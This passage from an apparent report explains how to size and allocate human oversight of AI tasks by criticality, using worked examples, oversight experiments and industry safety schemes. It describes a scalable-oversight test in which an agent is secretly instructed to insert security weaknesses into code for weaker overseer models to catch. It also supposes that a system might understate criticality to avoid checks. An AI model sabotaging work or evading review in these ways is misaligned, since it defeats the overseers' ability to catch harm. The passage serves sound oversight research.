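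Worst-case loss minus optimal loss therefore remains the better definition of what is at stake, and the objections to it are mainly about how to calculate it. An assessor often doesn't need to know the best policy. No dose can do better than leave the patient unharmed, for example, and where the optimal loss is unknown, the assessor can compare the worst case with present practice. The assessor should base the worst case on an analysis of how the work could fail, since the system's own ranking may be wrong. A complete search is rarely possible, because a task with five possible actions at each of 16 steps already has about 153 billion sequences.

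Random actions are also a poor guide to what a capable agent with the wrong aim could do. In the energy grid example, the safety margin would be large even though a skilled agent could cause a blackout in a few steps.

Where the danger is ordinary blunders, though, the average result of a random action can be more informative than the worst case. The 2024 paper gives an example with 21 possible actions, of which one earns 100 points and the others lose 100. In a second situation, the rewards are evenly spaced from −100 to 100. The gap between the best and worst actions is 200 points in both, but a random action falls short of the best by an average of about 190 points in the first and 100 in the second. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines criticality as the variability of the expected reward across actions. If variability is measured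 by variance, this definition ranks the two situations the wrong way round, giving about 1,814 for the first and 3,667 for the second.

### Asking permission before harmful actions

A system can rate the action it is about to take instead of the situation it is in. Spielberg and Azaria propose an agent that scores each action's potential harm from 0 to 1 and compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to ask permission. A household robot would fetch a shirt without asking, but ask before putting detergent in the salad.

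The score is supposed to be much easier to compute than a full judgement of what people want, because it is allowed to raise false alarms. For example, a robot that looks for the word "detergent" might needlessly ask before doing the laundry. Spielberg and Azaria suggest looking for dangerous verbs, dangerous objects and anything the owner especially values. Their example of the last is "Put the baby on the balcony!", which contains no dangerous word but could be very harmful in freezing weather.

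To set the threshold, Spielberg and Azaria would ask several people which actions in a sample need permission. The threshold is the highest score that still catches, say, 95% of those actions. If the robot considers 1,000 actions that need permission in a year, it takes about 50 of them without asking. The rule treats every missed action equally, so the missed 5% could include the most dangerous ones. The paper is a proposal, and they didn't build or test a scoring model.

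### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut and colleagues do without a harm score by having the system ask a mentor when a situation is unlike those it already knows. Each decision has some chance of causing a catastrophe, but the system never learns that chance. When it asks, it sees only what the mentor would do.

The impossibility result depends on situations that give no information about each other. Suppose there are 10,000 groups of situations, and knowing the mentor's answer in one group doesn't help predict it in the others. A system that asks about only a few groups has to guess in the rest, and is wrong half the time. Even if a wrong guess causes a catastrophe only once in 40,000 cases, the chance of making a million decisions without a catastrophe is about 1 in 270,000.

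The solution is to assume that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The system keeps a set of candidate rules for imitating the mentor, occasionally asks for help at random, and gives more weight to the rules that match the mentor's answers. Before acting, it checks how close the situation is to earlier ones where the mentor chose the action it is about to take. If none is close enough, it asks the mentor. The weighting keeps mistakes rare, and the check limits the harm from each one.

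The guarantee weakens as it takes more numbers to describe a situation. The table uses the rates in Plaut and colleagues' theorem for a million decisions. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so it shows only how quickly the guarantee weakens.

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of decisions on which the system asks | Extra chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
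| 2 | 25% | 6% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% |

If each case is described by ten numbers, the system would have to make about 10^42 decisions before the share on which it asks for help fell to 10%. A real system might do much better than its guarantee, but a patient's record contains far more than ten numbers.

The similarity assumption can also fail. If the records omit allergies, two patients can look identical even though a dose that is safe for one would kill the other. The guarantee also requires that the mentor is almost always safe and that the designer knows what kind of rule the mentor follows. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether a similar guarantee is possible when the system has only one attempt at a task and some of its actions permanently change what it can do next.

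### Raising caution after each failure

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let a group of weaker overseers restrain a stronger agent. The agent gives each possible action a score for usefulness, and each overseer gives it a score of its own. One action is the *baseline*, a safe default such as doing nothing. The penalty for any other action is the sum of the differences between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for the baseline. The system then picks the action with the highest value of

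$$\text{usefulness} - \lambda \times \text{penalty}$$

λ (lambda) sets the level of caution, and the system adjusts it after every decision:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here ℓ is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 otherwise, α is the target rate of harm, and η scales the adjustment. With α at 5% and η at 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful one, so the rate of harm settles at about one in 20 or lower.

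Above some level of λ, written λ̄, the penalty outweighs any gain in usefulness and the system always picks the baseline. The baseline is harmless by assumption, so λ can't rise much further. This limits how many failures can have pushed it up. After *N* decisions

$$\text{failure rate} \le \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{N}$$

where λ₀ is the starting level. If λ̄ is 3 and λ starts at zero, the guaranteed limit with these settings is 16% after 100 decisions and 5.1% after 10,000. It holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. If the system learns about each failure up to *D* decisions late, the limit rises by only *D*/*N*.

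Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each problem, with different amounts of effort, and the quickest solution was the baseline. Half the time, on average, the agent had a secret instruction to insert a security weakness into the most thorough solution. Ten overseers based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, examined each solution alongside four random files from the project.

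| Method | Solutions with an inserted weakness | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The failure rates were close to their targets, as expected from the theory, but the gain in usefulness was small. Using the 5% target solved seven more problems out of 300 than always choosing the baseline, and let through 15 weaknesses. That is worthwhile only if solving a problem matters more than twice as much as preventing a weakness.

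The overseers also added little in this experiment. Randomly choosing "no oversight" for one problem in 11 and the baseline for the rest would let through the same 5% and solve about 13.5% of problems. However, someone would have to know the right proportion in advance, while the method finds it from results and keeps adjusting. When Overman and Bayati raised the share of sabotaged solutions from 20% to 80% partway through, the method's failure rate stayed within about two percentage points of the target. The failure rate for a majority vote of the overseers with an adjustable threshold rose well above the target.

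The method did better in a text adventure with moral choices. Without oversight, the agent behaved unethically in 21.5% of its moves and earned an average reward of 54.0. With a target of 15%, the unethical share fell to 12.7% and the reward rose slightly to 55.5. With a target of 5%, the share fell to 6.2%, but the reward also dropped to 39.5.

### When one failure is too many

A guarantee on the long-run average suits an optimisation task, but not a safety-critical one. In a hospital that sets 500 doses a day, a 5% target for fatal doses would allow 25 deaths a day. Lowering the target to zero doesn't solve this, because λ rises only after a failure. If λ starts at 0, rises by 0.3 after each death and must reach 3 before the system always chooses the baseline, ten patients could die first. If the hospital started λ at 3, the system would always choose the baseline and be of no use.

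Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should complement monitoring of individual actions. It also requires a harmless baseline, which doesn't exist for a car heading at 70 mph towards a stationary lorry.

### When the system misjudges what is critical

Many of these methods use the system's own estimates to decide when a person should check a decision. This is convenient, but the same mistake can lead a system to a bad action and hide the need for a check. The program that counts only pain rates the criticality of the dosing decision at £200, so it wouldn't call the pharmacist. A capable system with an aim of its own might also understate a decision's criticality to avoid a check.

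The estimates are especially poor early in training, when an agent most needs advice. Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore had a person mark the critical situations before training began. Their agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal, and the short route led through mildly harmful squares. The person marked those squares and their neighbours as critical. Over 100 runs, the agent learnt faster with advice on these squares than with advice chosen by Torrey and Taylor's measure. The advantage was small when the agent could ask for advice 200 times and larger when it could ask 500 times. But the person could see the whole map, and people who assess real tasks can overlook dangers.

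A hospital could combine the program's estimates with a fixed rule that sends every dose above 10 mg to a pharmacist. The rule would catch the 20 mg dose even if the program rated it uncritical. Staff could also check a random sample of the decisions that the program rates as uncritical. If they find no serious mistakes in 300 independent decisions, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all decisions rated uncritical contain one. With 500 such decisions a day, there could still be as many as five serious mistakes daily.

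## Dividing limited oversight among tasks

While a pharmacist samples decisions that a program rated uncritical, other work goes unchecked. An organisation with several AI systems has the same problem on a larger scale, because it has to divide a fixed number of review hours among tasks that fail at different rates and cause different amounts of damage when they do.

### The allocation problem

Let *p* be the probability that a task fails in a given week, and *m*(*h*) the chance that reviewers miss the failure after *h* hours of checking. With *H* hours available, the planner chooses the hours for each task *i* to minimise

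$$\sum_i p_i\,C_i\,m_i(h_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i h_i = H$$

Using C here assumes that every failure causes the worst-case loss. That is reasonable for fatal doses, but most bad delivery plans waste far less than £4,000.

Imagine that the last hour spent on routes prevents £80 of expected loss, while one more hour on dosing would prevent £120. Moving an hour from routes to dosing saves £40. The planner can keep making such moves until the last hour prevents the same expected loss in every task that receives any time. A task receives no time if even its first hour would prevent less than that. In symbols, every task with some review time has the same value of

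$$-\,p_i\,C_i\,m_i'(h_i)$$

where *m*′ is the rate at which the chance of a miss changes with each extra hour. The rule works if each hour catches fewer failures than the one before. If reviewers needed three hours to understand a system before they caught anything, spending one hour on each of ten systems would achieve nothing.

In this invented example, a review firm has 20 hours a week to oversee three clients' AI systems. If it spends *h* hours on a system, its chance of missing a failure there is e^(−0.1*h*), so each extra hour catches about 10% of the failures still being missed. Payment limits hold the invoice agent's criticality at £100,000.

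| Task | *p* | C | *p* × C | Hours | Expected loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dosing | 0.001 | £2,000,000 | £2,000 | 9.0 | £815 |
| Delivery routes | 0.5 | £4,000 | £2,000 | 9.0 | £815 |
| Invoice payment | 0.01 | £100,000 | £1,000 | 2.0 | £815 |

A safety-critical task and an optimisation task get equal oversight time, because a rare death and a frequent waste of £4,000 have the same expected loss. The 20 hours of oversight reduce the total expected loss from £5,000 to £2,445. If the firm divided its time in proportion to criticality (C), dosing, the safety-critical task, would get 19 hours and the total would be about £3,200.

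The hours assigned to a task rise slowly with its stakes. Doubling *p* × C adds only 6.9 hours, so dosing gets about seven hours more than invoices. The last hour spent on each task prevents about £82 of expected loss, so if reviewers cost £60 an hour, the firm should hire them for about nine more hours.

The result is sensitive to the assumed severity. If a failed delivery plan wastes £1,000 on average, the expected loss from routes is £500, and routes get no review. Dosing gets 13.5 hours and invoices get 6.5.

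### When criticality should decide

The firm may not know how often the dosing program fails. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 weeks (nearly six years) without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 0.01 a week. If the planner assumes a rate of 0.01, they should assign all 20 hours to dosing, because even the twentieth hour spent on dosing prevents more expected loss than the first hour spent on routes would.

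| Hours for dosing, routes and invoices | Total loss if the true rate is 0.001 | Total loss if the true rate is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 9 and 2 | £2,445 | £9,780 |
| 20, 0 and 0 | £3,271 | £5,707 |

Too much caution costs £826 a week and too little costs £4,073, so Savage's regret rule favours spending all the oversight time on dosing if these are the only two options. A planner who thinks the two rates are equally likely can use their average, 0.0055, which leads to 18.5 hours for dosing and 1.5 for routes.

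Average loss can also be the wrong target. After nine hours of review, the chance of a fatal dose is about 1 in 2,450 each week. If the hospital accepts no more than 1 in 100,000, dosing needs 46 hours of review, regardless of how many parcels arrive late. The hospital has to meet that limit first, then divide any remaining time according to expected loss.

If the planner knows the failure rates well and every loss is tolerable, they can divide the hours using just *p* × C or, better, *p* times the average loss from a failure. Criticality matters most when *p* is poorly known or a single loss is unacceptable.

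### The formula for expected harm

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, use a similar product for the expected loss from one decision:

$$\text{expected loss} = f \times g \times v$$

Here *f* is the probability that the system fails, *g* is the probability that a failure leads to harm, and *v* is the average severity of that harm. The value of *g* depends on the system's automation level, a number from 0 to 1. *g* has the same role as *m*(*h*), and *v* replaces C. Using average severity avoids exaggerating ordinary failures, but it can hide a rare disaster.

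If harm always follows when a failed output is carried out and never happens otherwise, the middle factor provably equals the chance that a failed output is carried out. This makes the factor easier to measure, because an organisation can record how often staff stop failed outputs and how long they take to do so.

Srivastava and Sah give the example of a lender that processes 1,000 applications a month. The system fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With almost no human review, 85% of failures go through, for an expected loss of $1,275,000 a month. With human review, 15% go through and the expected loss is $225,000. If the reviewers cost $100,000 a month, the lender's net gain is $950,000 a month. The catch rates are assumptions, and Srivastava and Sah leave testing the formula on real incidents to later work.

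*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* also applies the formula to Knight Capital. It divides the firm's $440 million loss by a maximum exposure of $500 million and an automation level of 0.9, and concludes that the software was about 98% likely to fail. This treats a single loss as if it were an average. A firm whose software had a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing could have lost the same amount when it failed, so the likelihood of failure can't be inferred from the size of the loss.

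Srivastava and Sah divide a budget between preventing failures and catching them, so that the last dollar spent on each reduces expected loss by the same amount. They infer that highly automated organisations should move money towards catching failures, but this doesn't follow from the formula alone. For the lender without review, cutting the failure rate from 3% to 2% saves $425 per application, while cutting the share of failures that go uncaught from 85% to 84% saves $15. Review is a good investment in the example because it cuts that share from 85% to 15% for $100 per application.

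The formula also assumes that the failure rate doesn't depend on how much the organisation automates, and that harm always starts with a failure. *R-BED* drops both assumptions. It lets the failure rate and severity depend on the whole system, including its tools and permissions, and treats harm from intended behaviour or misuse separately. For example, a reviewer who looks only for errors won't object to a route planner that works as designed, even if its routes wake residents at five in the morning.

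### The allocation rule in *Minimal Oversight*

*Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) works out how much of each kind of work an AI system should do under supervision, rather than how to divide review hours. Let σ be the system's success rate on one kind of work before anyone corrects it, and let α be the share of that work it handles. The planner minimises the cost of supervision while meeting a target for the amount of successful work.

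The cost rises with α², so doubling the share costs four times as much. It is also divided by √(σ(1 − σ)), a weight from *Fisher information*, which measures how much a result reveals about an unknown success rate. Up to a ceiling for each kind of work, the best share is then proportional to

$$\sigma\sqrt{\sigma(1-\sigma)}$$

| Success rate before correction | Share of work, relative to the highest |
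|---|---|
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 77% |
| 75% | 100% |
| 95% | 64% |
| 99% | 30% |

Under the rule, a system that is right 99% of the time gets less than a third as much work as one that is right 75% of the time. Azevedo explains this by saying that review rarely finds errors in nearly perfect work. That is a good reason to review such work less, but a poor reason to give the system less of it. The rule also leaves out losses, so a dosing program and a program that formats address labels get the same share if their success rates are equal. Somebody would have to add the losses before the rule could divide oversight among tasks of different criticality.

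A simpler result in the paper is more useful here. To reach a target success rate *q* when reviewers catch a fraction *c* of the errors they look at, they must check at least this share of the outputs:

$$\frac{q-\sigma}{(1-\sigma)\,c}$$

If the system is right 55% of the time, reviewers catch 65% of errors and the target accuracy is 80%, reviewers have to check 85% of the system's work. With a target of 85%, the formula gives more than 100%, so even checking everything would not be enough. In that case, Azevedo advises against delegating the task in its present form. The organisation needs a better system, better reviewers or a smaller task.

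Azevedo also warns that good reviewers can hide a system's weakness. If the system is right two-thirds of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, customers see a success rate of 90%. A manager who looks only at that figure may give the system more freedom than its own accuracy justifies. The remedy is to record success rates both before and after correction.

The evidence for the theory comes from simulations. Sending work to suitable reviewers and checking the most uncertain items first raised the success rate from 54.5% to 57.9%. Losing review capacity lowered it by 10.6 percentage points, more than any other fault tested. Azevedo also applied the theory to a reconstructed software project with 2,400 items. The simulator uses the theory's assumptions, so the simulations mainly check the calculations. The main tests don't compare the theory with strong alternative methods. They also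 assume that every result is either right or wrong, that errors at different stages are independent, and that reviewers always catch the same fraction of errors.

### How much people catch

Experiments with people show that the fraction can vary widely. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked 113 people who didn't work in software to supervise an AI agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned work, and seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group of participants decided whether to approve each action. A second group decided only the cases that an AI model passed on to them, which included all seven unrequested actions. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

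| Method | Participants | Decisions per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| AI model passes on some actions | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Person sets rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

People who decided whether to allow each action spent about eight seconds on each decision and approved 40.3% of the unrequested actions. They also refused 5.9% of the actions that the agent's work required. One of the seven unrequested actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of this group approved, perhaps because it seemed helpful. Excluding that call, the group approved 32% of the unrequested actions.

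Setting rules in advance didn't help, because 114 of the 140 rules told the agent to ask each time. When it asked, the rule-setters approved 67% of the unrequested actions. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control. The groups weren't perfectly comparable, since Yan recruited some of the rule-setters later. Nobody had real money or messages at stake, and 18 actions are too few to show what happens when a reviewer gets tired.

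Expertise helps, but it doesn't prevent these mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because the suggestions didn't come from a working product, the experiment shows how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, but doesn't measure how often hospitals make such errors.

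*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review, reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which diagnoses were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice. It also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, and that explanations from the AI don't reliably help. So *m*(*h*) may fall most slowly for the outputs that most need checking.

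The benefit of AI advice also depends on who receives it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions sharply reduced the improvement. A planner should therefore estimate *m*(*h*) separately for different reviewers.

AI reviewers are easier to study than human reviewers because the experimenter can control how much they check. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked financial summaries that another AI had drafted. Each summary contained nine figures, some of which the reviewer could look up in the companies' official reports. It caught 32% of the defective drafts with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The first lookup was the most useful, but later ones caught defects at a fairly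 steady rate. An exponential curve fitted to the first result would predict 69% after three lookups, so the formula in the worked example can be too optimistic. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain because there were only 25 defective drafts at each level, and people may behave differently.

### Attention, false alarms and delay

The worked example also assumes that checking one task doesn't make reviewers worse at checking another. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews. Each review after that lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%.

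Suppose this decline starts after 25 reviews, and a pharmacist has 100 doses to check. If errors are spread evenly through the list, checking every dose catches 56% of them. If the 50 riskiest doses contain 80% of the errors, checking only those doses catches 70% of all errors.

Turan's own simulation uses 125 actions by coding agents. With the same limit of 25, the safest policy sends 64% of the actions to the reviewer and lets through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% when every action is sent. These figures are high partly because the automatic filter judged the actions poorly, and Turan had chosen many of them to be difficult. Reviewing fewer actions is safer here because of the assumed decline in attention, and Turan says that a study of real people is still needed.

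User reports suggest that the problem is real. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving AI agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and some users chose this setting to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what the action would do. The reports don't show how often reviews worked, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

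According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity both told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a central weakness. Microsoft argued that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that review can become a formality long before an accident reveals the problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving reviewers between tasks, tracking how their approval rates change as they tire, and keeping people who benefit from an approval out of the decision.

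False alarms add another cost. In the earlier refund example, one decision in 1,000 is wrong and loses the shop £100. A reviewer who catches 90% of those errors saves 9p per request on average. If the same reviewer wrongly stops 2% of the correct decisions, and each mistake costs £10 to sort out, the false alarms cost about 20p per request. Reviewing every request would therefore lose the shop about 11p per request, before paying the reviewer.

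Some false alarms are inevitable because reviewers disagree. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three experts judged 280 pieces of AI-assisted social science without knowing how each was produced. Their average agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

People can also fail to use an AI's correct answers. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors. Those with access to a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access. The doctors used the model as a reference and did not formally review its answers, so the trial is only indirect evidence about review.

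Checking can also use up the time the AI was meant to save. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians edited nearly all AI-drafted replies to patients before sending them, and that time savings were inconsistent.

Systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks. One possible reason is that some systems' errors are easier to identify in advance, so reviewers spend less time on correct work.

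Delay matters even when the reviewer makes the right decision. A patient stays in pain while waiting for a reviewer to approve a dose. A car at 70 mph covers about 31 metres every second, so nobody can approve an emergency stop in time.

### When people choose to check

A planner can allocate nine hours to a task, but the reviewers decide how carefully to use them. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can do a task by hand, pass it to an AI, or pass it to an AI and check the result. The worker weighs the chance of success against the effort, but the employer usually loses more than the worker does if the task fails.

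With *s* units of effort, the worker detects a fraction 1 − e^(−α*s*) of the AI's errors, where α is the worker's skill at checking. The curve has the same shape as in the worked example. Checking is worth the worker's time only if the benefit to the worker from the first unit of effort outweighs its burden.

Consider a worker who makes an AI's payment decisions final. The AI is wrong in one case in 100. An error that gets through costs the worker £50 in trouble and the company £5,000. The first minute of checking catches about 20% of errors and takes effort that the worker values at 30p. That minute saves the worker 10p and the company £10, so a worker who considers only their own costs approves the payment without looking. (These figures are invented, and they leave out the small cost of correcting an error.)

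Small changes can also make a worker's behaviour switch abruptly. The table uses the example values from Huang and colleagues, except that the AI's success rate in the last row is 66% instead of 65%. The worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand, using 1.3 units of effort, and can't spot the AI's errors.

| How the worker does the task | Value to the worker | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 3.20 | 7.11 |
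| AI with a 65% success rate | 3.10 | 4.90 |
| AI with a 66% success rate | 3.24 | 5.16 |

When the AI's success rate is 65%, the worker does everything by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. If the AI's rate rises to 66%, the worker gives it everything and the overall success rate drops to 66%, so a slightly better AI leaves the employer worse off. The employer can easily miss this drop if they measure only how many tasks the worker finishes.

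As remedies, Huang and colleagues consider training workers to spot AI errors, rewarding checking that the employer can observe, and giving workers a larger share of the benefit when the task succeeds. Buying a better AI can help or harm, depending on whether the worker's checking changes. They assume that workers calculate their own interests correctly, so their model includes professional pride and conscience only as part of the value workers place on success.

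Huang and colleagues also estimate the model's quantities for a real clinician who read 38 chest X-rays. A reading counted as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician alone was right in 44.7% of cases, the AI alone in 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI in 39.5%. Using the AI cut the clinician's average time from 173 to 117 seconds. From these results, they infer that the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors. But the clinician with the AI got 15 cases right and the AI alone got 14, so the estimate depends on a single X-ray. They present it as an illustration of how to fit the model to data, not as a test of the model.

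### When to restrict or withhold the task

More review is the wrong remedy when reviewers can't catch enough errors to meet the required standard. One such case is when, by Azevedo's formula, they would have to check more than 100% of the work. Another is when damage spreads before anyone can react, in which case limits on permissions help more than extra reviewers would.

Restricting a task can also free oversight time for others. In the worked example, dosing took nine of the 20 hours because the program could set a fatal dose. Suppose the hospital limits the program to doses of up to 10 mg, and these cannot kill any of the patients it handles. Dosing then needs almost none of the time, so routes get 13.5 hours and invoices get 6.5, and the total expected loss falls from £2,445 to about £1,041. This saves about £1,400 a week, minus the cost of having pharmacists set the higher doses.

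Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, give a more general reason to restrict an AI's tasks. They ask when a person should let an AI decide for them if its aims or beliefs may differ from theirs. They prove that a person who would hand over every possible decision must expect the AI to rank the options almost exactly as that person would if they knew the AI's beliefs and aims. Handing over only a limited kind of decision requires much less agreement.

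One example involves bets on rain. An adviser gives a 60% chance of rain on days when it will rain and a 40% chance on days when it won't. The person knows only that rain and no rain are equally likely. If a ticket costs 50p and pays £1 when it rains, the adviser buys it only on rainy days, for an average gain of 25p. If it costs 90p, the adviser always refuses it, even on rainy days when it would earn 10p. The person would disagree with that refusal if they knew the forecast, but delegating to the adviser is still at least as good as deciding alone, whatever the ticket costs.

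Trusting the adviser with bets on rain doesn't justify trusting it with a pension. Herrmann and colleagues also point out that a more capable agent may face different decisions from those a person would have faced, so its record on one kind of decision can become irrelevant as it becomes more capable. Their results assume that both sides choose consistently to maximise expected value, which current AI systems may not do.

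Before adding reviewers, an organisation should check whether its current ones are effective. *R-BED* counts a safeguard only if tests show that it works under realistic failures. Reviewers also need enough information, time, skill, authority and independence to overrule the system. If they approve most of the errors that testers plant, doubling their hours may only produce more careless approvals. The organisation should fix the review process, or restrict the system until it has.

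If a restricted task still has an unacceptable chance of a severe loss, the organisation should withhold it from the AI. For tasks with tolerable losses, it should use the AI if the expected loss plus the cost of review is lower than under present practice. Withholding a task can also do harm, because people make mistakes too. For example, if pharmacists make more fatal errors alone than with the software, excluding the software leads to more deaths.

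## Setting oversight rules by class of criticality

Staff who assign work to AI systems every day need rules they can apply without repeating the whole assessment. Regulators and companies therefore sort tasks or failures into a few classes and attach duties to each, such as a second signature or an independent test. They rarely calculate C for each task.

Oversight rules are set by class partly because C is often too uncertain for fine distinctions. Two careful assessors could put the loss from the same fatal dose at £2 million and £11 million because they used different figures for a death, but both would place it in a class called "could kill". A manufacturer also needs to know its duties before it designs a system, when nobody can yet estimate the losses in pounds.

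### Aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classifies the possible failures of an airliner's systems by their effects. Its *System Safety Assessments* (2024) sets the binding requirements, and its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives guidance on how manufacturers can meet them.

| Class of failure | Typical effect on passengers | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
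| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

A failure is classified by its severity, and each class has a maximum permitted probability. A manufacturer that makes a failure less likely gets closer to its target, but the failure stays in the same class.

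The figure of one in a billion comes from old accident records. Serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an airliner had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the resulting rate of one in 10 million among them. An organisation with many AI tasks could divide its accepted risk in the same way. If a hospital accepts one fatal error in 100,000 patient stays and each stay involves ten AI tasks, the chance of a fatal error in each task has to stay below one in a million.

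By the 3/*n* rule, one aircraft would have to fly for more than 340,000 years without a failure to show that the failure is this rare. Manufacturers instead analyse how several failures could coincide. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, so manufacturers have to include independent backups. The FAA also warns that a calculation alone generally cannot show that a catastrophic failure is rare enough, because the inputs are uncertain.

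Some probabilities can't be calculated. Emergency evacuations vary so much that the FAA exempts emergency lighting and some escape equipment from the probability limits and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. That approach would suit many AI tasks. Navaie treats one in a billion as only an analogy for AI alignment, which lacks long accident records, well-defined failures and systems that behave the same way from year to year. A hospital that can't estimate how often its dosing program fails can still require a maximum dose that the program can't change.

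When safety depends on the crew, the manufacturer has to check that the warning appears, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to put a probability on crew errors. If the warning is recognisable and the workload isn't excessive, the analysis may assume that the crew succeeds. This assumption would be far too generous for people who review an AI's work, given how many bad actions reviewers approved in experiments.

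### Road vehicles

ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, uses three factors:

- *Severity*, from 0 to 3, is how badly a failure could injure people.
- *Exposure*, from 0 to 4, is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous.
- *Controllability*, from 0 to 3, is how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm, with 3 the hardest.

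If any factor scores 0, no special safety duties apply. Otherwise, a table in the standard gives the level, and adding the three scores gives the same result. A total of 7 is level A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D, while 6 or less requires only ordinary quality management. Duties increase with the level. At level D, for example, someone independent of the department that developed the system must assess its safety.

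The level doesn't depend on how likely the system is to fail, and assessors ignore safety mechanisms built into the system. As in aviation, a manufacturer can't lower the level by adding one.

### Rating the doses and the routes

The standard covers only vehicles, but an assessor can borrow its factors for other tasks. For the drug dose, the steps are:

1. The worst dose kills the patient, so severity is 3.
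2. The hospital gives drugs every day that could kill at the wrong dose, so exposure is 4.
3. As in the earlier antidote example, staff notice 98% of overdoses in time. The standard's score is 1 if about 99% of people would avoid the harm and 2 if about 90% would, so controllability is 2.
4. The total is 9, which is level C.

If there were no antidote, controllability would be 3 and the dose would be at level D.

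The worst plan for the delivery routes wastes £4,000 and injures nobody, so severity is 0 and the rating stops at this first step. If the planner could keep a driver at the wheel for 16 hours, severity would be 3. If such shifts came up on a few days a year, exposure would be 2. An exhausted driver may well fail to avoid a crash, so controllability would be 3. The total would then be 8, or level B.

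Exposure isn't part of C. Controllability overlaps with C only slightly, because C falls only if somebody is certain to prevent the harm, whereas under the standard a 98% chance also counts. C does include financial losses, which the standard leaves out, so the invoice agent could lose £8 million and still score 0 for severity.

Neither the aviation scheme nor the automotive scheme uses the optimal loss. Both measure harm but not missed gains, so they are closer to L_worst − L_base than to C. Drug screening, for example, has a C of £101 million, but neither scheme would assign it a safety level.

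### The EU's high-risk category

The EU AI Act classifies systems mainly by what people use them for. A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, as it does for recruitment, credit scoring and border control. It can also be high-risk because it is a product that needs an outside safety inspection under the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. Many medical devices are in this group.

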